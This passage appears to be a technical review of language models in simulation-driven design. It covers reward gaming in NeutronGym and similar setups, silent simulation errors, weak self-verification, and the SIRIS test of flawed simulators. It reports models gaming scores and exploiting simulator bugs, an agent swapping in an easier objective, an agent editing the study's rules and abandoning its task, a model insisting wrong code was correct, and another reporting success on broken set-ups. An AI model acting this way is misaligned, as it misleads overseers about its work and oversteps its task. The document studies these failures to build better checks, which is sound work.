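Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, used a similar combination of gate and score for a different job. Their models write the solver itself, as a short program for a given equation. The method, RLVP, multiplies three factors:

reward = V × exp(−e/T) × exp(−d/S)

*V* is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The error *e* compares the solution with a hidden reference, and *T* sets how much error is tolerable. When *e* equals *T*, the error factor falls to 0.37. Because the factors multiply, a good score on one can't make up for a poor score on another.

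The remaining factor uses the *residual*, a measure of how badly a solution fails to satisfy the equation. Here *d* measures how far the program's residual is from the reference solution's, with *S* as its tolerance, and a residual below the reference's gets no extra credit. This is because a wrong solution can also have a small residual. For example, a temperature of zero everywhere satisfies the heat equation exactly, even if the object started out hot.

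Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on eight kinds of equation from 0% to 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 24% on the same tasks. Neither model could run its program and correct it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would do in a loop.

Cai and colleagues also tested the effect of rewarding accuracy. Their model succeeded 58% of the time when rewarded only for valid programs and 71% when also rewarded for accuracy. Adding the residual factor gave the 68% above, so there is no sign that it helped. Leaving out the accuracy factor lowered the success rate by much less than the 60 points in NeutronGym, probably because the reward for a valid program was easier to earn. The researchers had trained the model on working solvers before reinforcement learning began.

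### High scores for the wrong thing

A design or answer *games* its score when it earns a high score without doing the task. This doesn't require any intention to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases from machine learning, gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could earn its reward by hiding things in the wrong cupboards.

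In *WorldSolver* (2026), a study in which models write physics simulations, one task was to simulate an elastic ball that hits a wall, flattens and recovers its shape. GPT-5.6 Sol's ball hardly moved, but the simulation scored fairly high for physics because it conserved mass and kept the ball's mesh intact, and no criterion required a collision. In another task, an arch that collapsed scored almost the same as one that stayed up, though a separate score for appearance reflected the collapse.

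Ding and Do documented nine faults in NeutronGym's own rewards and tasks, which makes it an unusually detailed record of how such scores fail.

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A search for the most intense signal collected neutrons that had missed the sample's scattering entirely | Upper and lower limits on the width of the pattern |
| An optimiser ignored the permitted ranges and made a guide 2.1 m wide | Discard designs outside the ranges |
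| The best of 30 noisy results missed its own target when simulated again | Simulate the winner again |
| The grader mistook an extra monitor for the main detector | Identify monitors by function and position |
| Random noise put a legitimate design above a physical bound | Require enough recorded events |
| The widest pinholes solved 8 of 25 scattering tasks | Check the geometry for leaks |
| One fixed design solved about half the tasks in each of two families | Vary the requirements and test fixed designs |
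| A rule that copied two numbers from the prompt solved 96.3% of the guide tasks | Test such rules before training |
| In a quarter of the bender tasks, the hidden design did nothing | Require the hidden design to change the beam |

Ding and Do describe all nine as ways to score without designing anything, but two of them could instead cause good designs to fail. The mistaken monitor made correct instruments fail, and the noise threatened to reject a good one. People are more likely to investigate a suspicious success than a failure.

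A scattering instrument has a beamstop, a block that absorbs the neutrons that the sample didn't deflect. The widest pinholes scored well because they let some of these neutrons pass around the beamstop and reach the detector, which counted them as signal. One such design scored 11,992 times its target. An upper limit on the pattern's width couldn't detect this leak, because the leak brightens the centre and makes the pattern narrower.

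### Testing a task without a model

An earlier family of guide tasks could be solved with the copying rule, which nearly led to a false conclusion about training. The aim was to deliver as many neutrons as possible. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18.0% to 98.7%, well above the 77.3% of an untrained model four times its size. But the best designs lay at two limits stated in the prompt, one on the beam's divergence and the other on the width of the exit. A few lines of code that copied these limits did about as well as the trained model, so its high success rate was not evidence of design skill.

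Ding and Do therefore test every new task family without a model before they use it. They submit a fixed design to every task, try each task's solution on all the others, and try rules that copy numbers from the prompt. They reject the family if a copying rule works or if the best fixed design might solve more than 20% of tasks, allowing for sampling error. In the guide match family, the best fixed design solved 4.0% of tasks.

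These tests depend on how thoroughly someone searches for a shortcut. For the scattering tasks, a search over a coarse grid of fixed designs found one that solved 12%, but a design between the grid points solved 51%. The tests also missed a fault in the first bender family. Benders are meant to filter out short wavelengths, but in a quarter of the tasks the hidden bender filtered nothing, so any bender that let everything through would pass. The tests missed this because many different designs worked, and no single one passed more than 10.7% of tasks.

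Ding and Do found this fault by counting how often a trained model reused a design. Its 141 successes contained only 42 different designs, while the 230 successes on guide match contained 225. But the corrected bender family repeats designs even more, with 63 different designs in 227 successes, because both of its targets depend on a single cut-off wavelength. Repetition is therefore a reason to check for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there is one.

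### Four rules for the stent

Starostina and colleagues wrote four rules to prevent loopholes in the stent's score:

1. They fixed the objective, limits and tolerances before the first call to the model.
2. A design that fails to build, mesh or solve uses up a simulation and never counts as valid.
3. Every limit is an absolute value or the original design's own value, never a percentage.
4. Two designs count as different only if their scores differ by more than the rebuild noise.

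The rule against percentages concerns the stent's shortening as it expands. The original is 38.74 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.43%. If the limit were 3.43%, a 41 mm stent could shorten by 1.40 mm, more than the original, and still pass as an improvement because that is only 3.41% of its length. In tests with single calls, two of the three answers from a model that knew the part was a stent lengthened it. Longer legs can also reduce strain, so the lengthening may not have been an attempt to lower the percentage, but a percentage limit would have rewarded it anyway.

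Fixing the objective in advance matters when the agent can change it. Halfway through the last of Kharel and colleagues' photonics tasks, the agent proposed and adopted a new objective, maximising bandwidth directly instead of holding the impedance and index to fixed targets. Bandwidth may well be what an engineer wants from a modulator, but scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable. An agent that can replace its objective can also choose an easier one.

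### Exploiting the simulated physics

The beamstop leak exposed a fault in the score, since the simulation was right that neutrons would leak. In other cases, the score measures the right thing but the simulator computes it wrongly, and the search finds designs that benefit from the error. Dharna and colleagues similarly distinguish satisfying a badly stated goal from breaking the intended constraints of an environment. The two problems need different remedies, because a better objective doesn't correct a simulator's errors.

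In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) encountered both problems in one project. They sought three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that would collect more energy over a day than a flat panel on the same area of roof. A language model wrote code that generated the panels' positions, and a simulator traced rays of sunlight to calculate how much energy the panels would absorb on 21 June in Boston.

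The first search found structures about four times as good as the flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The simulator calculated only light, so the score didn't penalise this. The researchers added a check that starts from the panels on the ground and follows shared corners from one panel to the next. If it can't reach every panel, the design receives a heavy penalty.

The next search exploited a numerical error. It produced stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The ray tracer checked for obstacles only at discrete intervals and with limited numerical precision, so it failed to register some panels as solid when panels were this close together. Light passed through one panel and reached another, so the simulation counted the same sunlight more than once, which is impossible in a real structure.

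A coding agent and a human expert examined the winning designs, and the agent then corrected the simulator or the score before the next search. After these corrections, the best design with the same panel area as an earlier human-designed open cube collected 2.9% more energy than the cube, a much smaller gain than the first search had suggested. The method removes only the exploits that somebody notices.

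The valid designs are still tailored to the single day used for scoring. One has partitions tilted by exactly 19 degrees, which matches the sun's angle from vertical at noon in Boston on 21 June. In late December that angle is about 66 degrees. Brenner and colleagues chose one day for illustration, but a structure for a real roof would need a score covering the whole year.

Optimisers can run into such errors even without a language model. Tosca kept lowering the stress in the stent partly because the simulated stress stopped rising beyond a certain strain. In the machine-building game, Zhang and colleagues found that some odd-looking machines scored well by exploiting the game's physics. Appearance alone is a poor test, though, because some sensible-looking machines failed when simulated.

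### Physical bounds

A *physical bound* is a limit that no real design can exceed. A result above the bound must come from an error, so ordinary code can reject it without identifying the error or the best design.

For neutron beams, the bound comes from a conservation law. Mirrors can concentrate a beam into a smaller area only by spreading it over a wider range of angles. More precisely, passive optics can't increase the density of neutrons in *phase space*, which combines position with direction and speed. The intensity *I* at a monitor therefore satisfies

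I ≤ Φ A Ω Δλ

Here Φ is the brightness of the source, *A* the area of the monitor, Ω the range of directions it accepts (as a solid angle), and Δλ the range of wavelengths.

Suppose a source emits 10⁸ neutrons per second per square centimetre, per steradian and per ångström of wavelength. A 2 by 2 cm monitor accepts directions within ±0.5° horizontally and vertically, and a wavelength band of 1 ångström. Its area is 4 cm² and its solid angle is about 0.0003 steradians, so it can receive at most about 122,000 neutrons per second. If a simulation reports 200,000, something is wrong, and we can tell without inspecting the instrument's mirrors.

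NeutronGym rejects results more than 10% above the bound. The margin is necessary because the simulation is random and slightly approximate. Good guide designs reached 93% to 99% of the bound, and the highest legitimate result among 56 extreme designs was 101.6%. One legitimate design reached 114% when its monitor had recorded only 250 events, then fell to 99% with ten times as many simulated neutrons. NeutronGym now applies the bound only when the monitor has recorded enough events.

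Ding and Do derived the bound only for the two families that maximise intensity. Guide match and the other families used for the main training results have no such check, because extra intensity does not raise the score when the aim is to match a target.

A bound also can't rule out designs that are possible but useless. The neutrons that leaked past the beamstop had come through the instrument's pinholes, so they obeyed the conservation law even at 11,992 times the target, and it took a check of the geometry to catch them. A bound is better suited to the solar panels, since no structure can absorb more sunlight than enters the space around it. Checking the total against that limit could reveal light counted several times, if the overcounting pushed the total above the limit.

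## Simulations that finish but are wrong

Suppose someone setting up the cantilever simulation enters a load of 20 N instead of 200 N. The 10 mm bar passes because it sinks by only 1.7 mm in the simulation, although it would sink by 16.7 mm under the real load. The simulation doesn't crash, so there is no error log to guide a repair, and the loop keeps looking for lighter bars. It ends with a bar 9.4 mm thick, which sinks by 2 mm in the simulation but would sink by 20 mm in reality.

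The mistake shows up in the forces at the wall, which must balance the load. They should add up to 200 N, but here they add up to 20 N. The 200 N has to come from the specification, because the wall forces will match the 20 N load in the input file.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort agents' mistakes by their consequences. Their simulations follow the motion of atoms in time steps of a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). If a user requests steps of 2 femtoseconds, the agent can get this wrong in three ways:

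- With 1 femtosecond, the run takes longer but the result is still valid. This is a *benign* error.
- With 10 femtoseconds, the simulation crashes. This is a *loud* error, as is any result that is obviously impossible.
- With 3 femtoseconds, the run finishes and the results look plausible, but they are physically wrong. This is a *silent* error.

The moderate mistake is therefore more dangerous than the extreme one.

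Park and colleagues measured how often each kind of error occurs in Paimon, their system, which divides the work among several agents and has a committee of language models review it. The task was to calculate how fast lithium ions spread through a battery electrolyte. Of 30 complete runs, 22 had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent ones. A single GPT-5 agent with the same instructions and tools passed 17 of 30 runs, with one loud error and 12 silent ones. The researchers caution that a single agent could do better than this.

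Whether an error is silent can depend on whether the agent warns about it. In four of Paimon's runs, the ions' movement had not settled into a clear enough trend, and the instructions called for a longer simulation. The agent reported a value anyway. The researchers counted the error as benign in three of these runs because the agent added a warning, and as silent in the fourth because it gave none.

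A single wrong word in a script can cause a silent error. In a separate test of scripts by the smaller GPT-5-mini, the instructions required removing the overall drift of the sample, but the agent chose an option that subtracts only the average motion of the lithium ions. Only 1% of its scripts passed. When a stronger model marked the relevant parts of the manual, 66% passed.

Newer language models still make silent errors. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 build factory simulations in 243 attempts. The agents produced 207 valid simulations and ran out of tokens six times. The other 30 simulations ran normally but gave wrong answers.

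These 30 failures include only a few distinct mistakes. In 15 of them, the agent stopped two machines for the operator's break but left the operator booked as busy. Nine more came from a task with the phrase "demand has doubled" in its description, although the model already included the doubled demand. All nine agents that attempted the task doubled the demand again, and the wording is arguably to blame.

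### One novice and a graphene furnace

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents how such errors arise and persist while someone builds a simulation. The lead researcher had a background in electrical engineering but had never studied fluid mechanics or heat transfer. With help from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the researcher simulated the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. In this process, methane flows through a hot tube at low pressure and leaves carbon on a copper foil.

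Asking for the whole simulation at once failed every time. The researcher then built it in six stages: temperature, methane transport, gas flow, the effect of heat on the flow, methane transport in a gas of varying density, and finally the reaction on the copper. Each stage had to meet a numerical criterion before the next could begin.

**Methane that seemed to disappear.** The simulation needs an equation for how the gas carries methane along. In a steady flow with no reaction, the correct one is

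∇·(ρuY) = ∇·(ρD∇Y)

where *ρ* is the density of the gas, *u* its velocity, *Y* the share of its mass that is methane, and *D* the rate at which methane diffuses. The left side is the methane that the flow carries out of a small region, and the right side is what diffusion brings in. Without literature guidance, both assistants used ∇·(uY) on the left, with no density.

At constant density this makes no difference. But here the gas heats up from 300 K to 1,273 K, which cuts its density to about a quarter and makes it flow about four times as fast. Since *ρu* stays constant along the tube, the correct equation allows *Y* to stay constant too. If we ignore diffusion, the wrong equation instead keeps *uY* constant, so *Y* falls to 300/1,273, or 24% of its starting value, as the gas speeds up, even though no methane has reacted.

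The methane seemed to disappear in the hot zone around the copper, where a real reaction would use it up. Its share fell by less than 1% in a patch centred on the copper in one version, and to about 27% of its starting value across much of the furnace in another. The ready-made component for this term in MOOSE, the simulator, had no input for density, so the fix needed a different formulation.

**An error with a good explanation.** The last stage tracks *θ*, the share of the copper that graphene covers. It changes at the rate

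dθ/dt = (deposition − etching) / Γ

where Γ is the amount of carbon in a complete layer. Carbon can settle only on bare copper, so the deposition rate needs a factor of (1 − θ), which slows it to zero as the foil fills up. Hydrogen also etches carbon away again.

Even with literature guidance, Claude's first version left out both the (1 − θ) factor and the etching. The second included the factor but used a fixed methane concentration, inconsistent units and a reaction boundary that had no effect. The third used an inverted formula for gas density. Claude defended all three by arguing that the process has a low Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction uses up a gas with how fast fresh gas arrives.

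The argument was convincing because a low Damköhler number does explain why the methane level hardly changes, but it doesn't explain how quickly graphene covers the copper. In the third version, graphene covered 98.5% of the foil within half a second. When the researcher questioned this, Claude repeated its defence, then gave a more detailed one, then reframed it with the same conclusion. Only a manual audit of the equations and code found the faults.

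A rough calculation would have shown that half a second is impossible. Dividing Γ by the deposition rate gives the approximate time needed to fill the foil, which Chiang and He put at around 100 seconds. The values they list for GPT's models give about 880 seconds. GPT made a similar mistake in both of its attempts, attributing the absence of visible reaction to the low Damköhler number when errors in density and units had caused it.

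In the third stage, GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 m/s. The researchers call this error "silent drift" because the value passed that stage's check and remained for 13 more prompts before anyone noticed. The correct value, 3.45 m/s, is easy to calculate. The gas supply is 100.5 cm³ per minute at standard pressure and temperature. At the furnace's pressure of 0.8 torr and the inlet temperature of 300 K, it expands to about 1,750 cm³ per second, which is then divided by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm². The wrong value is 4.2 times as large, which matches the ratio of the furnace temperature (1,273 K) to the inlet temperature, so GPT may have used the furnace temperature by mistake.

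### What the literature directives changed

In one condition, the researcher gave the assistants four directives from published work, one of which was to include density in the transport equation. The table shows how many prompts each assistant needed.

| Stages | GPT, no directives | GPT, directives | Claude, no directives | Claude, directives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
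| All | 36 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

The number of prompts for the last stage fell by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude. Explicit wording seemed to matter. A literature summary mentioned that hydrogen etches graphene, but Claude included the etching only after the researcher made this an explicit requirement. The directives didn't prevent every error they covered. Claude put density into the flow term as instructed but left it out of the diffusion term.

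The study covers one person's work on one furnace. It is better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they do, and the savings may not carry over to other projects. The researcher worked through every condition, so experience from earlier attempts could have shortened later ones. GPT changed version partway through the condition without directives. The researcher also classified the errors without an independent reviewer, and the paper's account of them is not always consistent. One passage says the upside-down density formula made a reaction far too fast, while another says it left the reaction almost absent. The chemistry in the final model still relies on estimates that nobody has fitted to measured growth rates. Both assistants are also well behind current models.

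### A bar with a known answer

Starostina and colleagues tested whether models could write a simulation set-up themselves, using a problem with a known answer. Five widths define the shape of a metal bar, and the bar is pulled until it deforms permanently. The task was to minimise the strain without using more metal or reducing the pulling force. The best design is a bar of uniform width. Each model had to write the simulator's input, the script that reads the results, the objective and the limits.

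| Model | Sessions with a correct set-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1 of 9 |

The five stronger models had a correct set-up in ten sessions and found the uniform bar in nine of them. In five sessions, Qwen 3.5 never got its starting design to run, though three of these took place before the researchers fixed how the solver's error messages reached the model. In three other sessions, it accepted a set-up that ran but measured something else, and reported success. One of these bars was elastic, so it could not deform permanently. Another had a pulling force of zero, and the third showed no strain.

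If the measured force is zero for every bar, a limit that requires each new design to have at least the original's force is useless, because every design meets it. The same language model had improved a stent design in a simpler problem when the researchers supplied the set-up, so it could use simulation results even though it could not reliably produce them.

### Why a model's own approval is weak evidence

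Current agents almost always check their work, but the checks miss many errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They rebuilt each agent's first complete solution, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with the agent's own check. When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when they reported no error, the solution was correct only about 52% of the time. These averages imply that roughly 31% of all first solutions were correct, so solutions that passed the agent's check were more likely to be correct than first solutions in general.

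*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) had six models write finite element programs in two agent systems that let them run and revise their code. About 27% of the submitted programs were wrong. Language models then examined all 249 failures. In 73%, the agent's tests did not cover enough cases, and in 70%, the agent relied on general consistency checks. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program. These shares are approximate because the three judging models disagreed on more than half of the cases, which a fourth model then decided.

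When one model writes both the program and the test, it is hard to avoid the same error in both. If the model leaves density out of the transport equation in the program, it will probably leave it out of the test too. A model that is good at writing programs may also write poor tests. Without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program 87% of the time, the best result of 15 models. But only 50% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 83% for GPT-6 Astra.

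Models may also be biased towards their own work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that language models give higher scores to text they recognise as their own. Panels of different models reduce this bias but don't make the judgement fully independent. The evidence comes from models judging text, so it may apply less strongly to simulations.

A separate reviewer can help. In another script test by Park and colleagues, on heat conduction, adding reviewers raised the pass rate from 72% to 95%, though the reviewers used a stronger model than the script writer. Hamdi and colleagues tried a separate tester that could run the program but not read its source code. Their best pairing had an 89% chance of getting a task right three times in a row, while no single agent exceeded 79%. The pairs used Fable 5.1 and Astra, which the researchers did not test as single agents,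 so the models may account for some of the gain.

Reviewers make mistakes too. In one session on Starostina and colleagues' simpler stent problem, a reviewer wrongly objected to an exact formula for volume. The agent accepted the objection, edited the study's rules and abandoned the official task.

### Five errors in a steel bar

Checks are more reliable when they compare the simulation with something the model didn't produce. The table shows four checks on the 20.5 mm bar, which should sink by 1.93 mm.

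| Error | Simulated deflection | Wall forces against 200 N | Bending formula | Finer mesh | Load removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 N entered for 200 N | 0.19 mm | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Stiffness of aluminium instead of steel | 5.5 mm | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Only one piece in the mesh | 1.45 mm | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| An upward force of 20 N left over from an earlier test | 1.74 mm | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
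| Length misread as 0.4 m, in the formula as well | 0.99 mm | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The formula catches the first four errors, but most designs worth simulating have no exact formula. The last error passes every check because both calculations use the same misread length. A check on the turning force at the wall would catch it if someone takes the length from the original specification. None of these checks shows whether a rigid wall is a fair description of the real one.

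### Criteria, estimates and limiting cases

Criteria fixed in advance make it harder to explain a bad result away. If the foil must take at least 10 seconds to fill, a result of half a second fails regardless of the Damköhler number. But a criterion can miss errors that don't change the quantity it checks. Chiang and He's criterion for gas flow required the speed at the centre to be twice the inlet speed, and GPT's velocity error passed because it scaled both speeds equally.

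A criterion can also be wrong. The factor of two is right for a round tube, but the researchers simulated a flat two-dimensional cross-section, where the factor should be 1.5.

Hand calculations catch wrong magnitudes, including those caused by unit errors. In two of the factory attempts, the agents read minutes as hours. Both still found the best arrangement of storage space, but they reported an output 60 times too low. Comparing the output with the speed of the slowest machine would probably have revealed the error. But an estimate that is good only to within a factor of two can't catch a 10% error, and whoever makes it has to know which formula applies.

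A *limiting case* is a simplified version of the problem with a known answer. If the furnace reaction is switched off, the methane level should stay the same from inlet to outlet, so a drop of more than 0.01% means the transport equation is faulty. This test can't detect the missing (1 − θ) factor, because that factor is part of the reaction. The uniform bar can expose a set-up that measures the wrong thing, but it can't show that the same language model will write a correct set-up for a stent.

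Taverniers and colleagues tested their simulator on a limiting case with an exact solution, in which a load slowly squeezes water out of a layer of soil. The largest errors were 0.3% for pressure and 1.1% for displacement. This confirms the simulator's results for one combination of fluid flow and deformation, but not for their harder simulations, which include carbon dioxide, brine and geological faults.

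### Balances and finer meshes

A conservation balance checks that whatever goes into a system either comes out or stays there. It catches leaks and double counting, but a simulation of the wrong problem can still balance perfectly. One of Taverniers and colleagues' tasks called for injecting carbon dioxide at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days and then stopping. The model's inputs specified 5 or 10 kg per second with no stop. The stored gas still matched the injected gas, so the mass balance passed. Claude's third graphene model also had an almost perfect mass balance, even though its foil filled about 200 times too fast.

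To see what such checks miss, the researchers put seven faults into another underground simulation and switched off the checks on its input. Five faults stopped the run or failed a physics check. The other two, a negative rock density and a sealing layer as permeable as the storage rock, ran to completion and passed every physics check. A simple input check can reject a negative density, but catching the wrong permeability requires comparing each layer with the request.

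Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tried eight general checks on their factory models. One was Little's law, which says that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend there. If 10 parts arrive per hour and each stays for half an hour, the factory should hold five on average. The eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models and 21 of the 207 valid ones. Fifteen of the 16 had the operator error, which was caught by a check the researchers had written after seeing that kind of failure. The other used the wrong time unit but was flagged for an unrelated reason. None of the checks detected a misread specification, because a model of the wrong factory can still be internally consistent.

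Refining the mesh, which exposed the one-piece bar, can also reveal a false improvement. In Starostina and colleagues' simpler stent problem, a classical optimiser appeared to reduce the strain by 4.8%, but on a finer mesh the gain was only 0.4%. The language models' gains changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, so they were mostly real. Engineers should refine time steps in the same way, and other simulators need equivalent checks. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes programs that ran normally but gave wrong results because they kept too little detail about the quantum state.

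Refining the mesh can't reveal a wrong load, material or equation, and it multiplies the computation required. Taverniers and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet established numerical convergence for their two most complex simulations.

### Building in stages, or building twice

Adding one piece of physics at a time makes it easier to find where an error came from. If a working flow simulation goes wrong after heat is added, the heat is the first thing to check. Working in stages doesn't help with errors that have no effect until later. GPT left the copper foil out of the furnace, and nothing looked wrong until the fourth stage, when the gas should have been flowing around it. The error in the inlet velocity lasted even longer because later stages reused the value without rechecking it. Each stage should therefore repeat the important earlier checks.

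Comparing two models of the same system can catch errors that no general check covers. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira planted 45 faults in correct factory models. Building and running the models caught four, the eight general checks caught 11, and comparison with a reference model caught 32. But a reference model takes as much work as the original, and the comparison can't catch a mistake that both models share.

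The reference model can also be wrong. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild a published simulation of a welding workshop in two different simulation tools. The rebuilt models disagreed with the expert-built original, which led the researchers to find an error in the original. After they corrected it, the models agreed to within 1%. Claude worked from a specification that the researchers had written from the published model, so any mistake copied into the specification would have gone unnoticed.

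## When the simulator itself misleads

Every simulator leaves something out. The bending formula for the steel bar assumes a rigid wall, and the stent simulation omitted crimping. A loop can therefore produce the wrong design even when the load and material are correct and the mesh is fine enough. Whether this happens depends less on the size of the simulator's error than on whether the error varies between designs.

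### When an error changes the choice

Suppose a simulator predicts a cost of 100 for design A and 110 for design B, where lower is better. It leaves out part of each design's real cost, which we can write as *d*(A) and *d*(B). Choosing A is a mistake when

d(A) − d(B) > predicted cost of B − predicted cost of A

The right-hand side is A's predicted lead, which is 10 here. If the omitted costs are 5 for each design, the real costs are 105 for A and 115 for B, so A is still better. If the omitted costs are 25 for A and 5 for B, the real costs are 125 for A and 115 for B, so B is better.

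Omitting a cost of 500 from each design would not change the choice either, so a simulator can be badly wrong about every value and still rank the designs correctly. This holds only when designs are compared with each other. If a valid design may cost at most 103, omitting a cost of 5 is enough for the simulator to pass A when it should fail.

A design with a large lead in simulation is more likely to stay ahead once the omitted penalty is counted. If an engineer knows that this penalty is between 0 and 8 for any design, two designs' penalties can differ by at most 8, so a design that leads by 10 will stay ahead. Leads shrink late in a search, but the designs also become more alike, so their omitted penalties probably do too.

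Hwang and colleagues give an example from data centres in which several processors each run a copy of a language model. After reading a long document, a processor can answer the follow-up questions itself or send the processed document to a less busy processor. In the system they describe, all transfers leaving a processor share one network connection and have to queue. Their flawed simulator gives every pair of processors its own connection, so the transfers never wait. The table shows the time within which 95% of requests finish.

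| Workload | Policy | Flawed simulator | Omitted delay | Corrected simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter documents | Move | 2.83 s | 0.20 s | 3.03 s |
| Shorter documents | Stay | 3.47 s | 0 | 3.47 s |
| Longer documents | Move | 1.65 s | 0.41 s | 2.06 s |
| Longer documents | Stay | 1.82 s | 0 | 1.82 s |

With shorter documents, the simulator predicts a 0.64 s lead for moving but omits a 0.20 s delay, so moving is still the better policy. With longer documents, it predicts a lead of only 0.17 s and omits a 0.41 s delay, so staying is better.

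### Thirteen models and 29 pairs of problems

Hwang and colleagues built their *SIRIS* test from 29 pairs of problems like this one. Both problems in a pair have the same four candidate designs, the same simulator flaw and the same recommendation from the flawed simulator. Only the workload differs. The original simulator, without the flaw, recommends the same design as the flawed one in the *upheld* problem and a different design in the *overturned* problem. Each model could read the system's specification, the designs, and the flawed simulator's code and results, but was not told what was wrong with the simulator.

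If *U* is a model's accuracy on upheld problems and *O* its accuracy on overturned ones, the two main measures are

judgment J = (U + O)/2

disposition D = (U − O)/2

A model that always follows the simulator gets every upheld problem right and every overturned one wrong, for a *J* of 50 and a *D* of +50. A model that always rejects the recommendation gets a *J* of at most 50 and a negative *D*. Only a model that can tell when the flaw matters will get a *J* well above 50.

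| Model | J without a simulator | U | O | J | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 30 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 37 | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 82 | 45 | 63 | +18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27 | 99 | 0 | 49 | +49 |
| Always follow the simulator | – | 100 | 0 | 50 | +50 |

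*Selected models, in per cent. The last four columns cover final choices with the flawed simulator.*

Two models stand out, and the other eleven have a *J* between 49 and 67. With the original simulator, twelve of the thirteen models scored at least 97, so a test that used only a sound simulator would barely have distinguished them. Grok 4.7 scored 90. In all 18 of its errors with that simulator, it questioned the simulator's measured costs and abandoned a sound recommendation.

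Finding the flaw was not enough. By Hwang and colleagues' counts, 1,238 responses identified it, and 319 of those, about a quarter, still chose the wrong design:

- 190 kept the recommendation although the flaw had made it wrong.
- 102 dropped a recommendation that was still valid.
- 27 rejected a wrong recommendation but replaced it with another wrong design.

Astra named the flaw in all 174 of its responses but still dropped seven valid recommendations, and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped 18. Among the eight models whose losses the researchers measured, dropping a valid recommendation typically made the slowest requests 14% slower.

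The models often went wrong because they didn't estimate the size of the effect. On the problem with longer documents, Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the shared connection would raise the moving time to about 2.02 s, close to the correct 2.06 s, and rightly switched its recommendation to staying. On the problem with shorter documents, it found the same flaw but wrote of "severe contention" without calculating anything, and wrongly switched again. GPT-6.1 Sol calculated a corrected time of 3.03 s for that problem and kept the recommendation.

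The researchers asked each model to review its first choices. Across all thirteen models, the reviews corrected 179 wrong choices but made 50 correct ones wrong. In 46 of those 50, the model dropped a valid recommendation. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations they had rejected too quickly, while most of the others improved by dropping wrong ones.

The wording of the review request probably matters. On ten of the pairs, the researchers also asked the models to check whether the flaw affects all the designs equally, and not to drop a recommendation merely because a flaw exists. The models then solved both problems of a pair in 74 of 120 attempts, compared with 61 under the standard review, and kept 119 of 120 valid recommendations instead of 108. Telling the models to read the simulator's code and check it against the specification had a more mixed effect.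 GPT-5.6 Sol identified the flaw far more often and solved 25 more overturned problems, but 16 fewer upheld ones.

### Simulator code and simulator outputs

Hwang and colleagues also varied which evidence two models could read. "Code" in the table includes the simulator's measured costs and configuration. Predictions are the final scores, and execution records show what happened to each request.

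| Evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol, J (D) | GPT-6.1 Sol, J (D) |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 30 (+9) | 37 (−8) |
| Flawed code | 59 (+11) | 89 (−5) |
| Flawed code and execution records | 47 (+36) | 87 (+2) |
| Flawed code and predictions | 55 (+28) | 79 (−12) |
| Flawed code and both outputs | 63 (+24) | 86 (−7) |
| Correct code, no outputs | 68 (−2) | 93 (−5) |

Both models did nearly as well, or slightly better, when they had only the code. Only one kind of output, the execution records, made their judgments less accurate. With these records, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on overturned problems fell from 48% to 10%, presumably because a detailed record of a simulated run looks like evidence that the run was realistic.

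In a side test, models received the predictions but no code. They solved 104 of 120 upheld problems and only 13 of 120 overturned ones. This resembles an ordinary design loop, where the model reads a summary and never sees how the simulator works. Few models could usefully read the source code of a large finite element program, and many such programs are closed source. A written list of what the simulation leaves out might serve the same purpose as the code, but none of these studies tested this.

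The results cover only one kind of system, one simulator and seven planted flaws. A careful reader could find each flaw by comparing the code with the specification, but the specification of a real bracket or stent rarely lists what its simulator ignores. The correct answers also come from another simulator, not from running the designs on real machines.

### The best of many noisy scores

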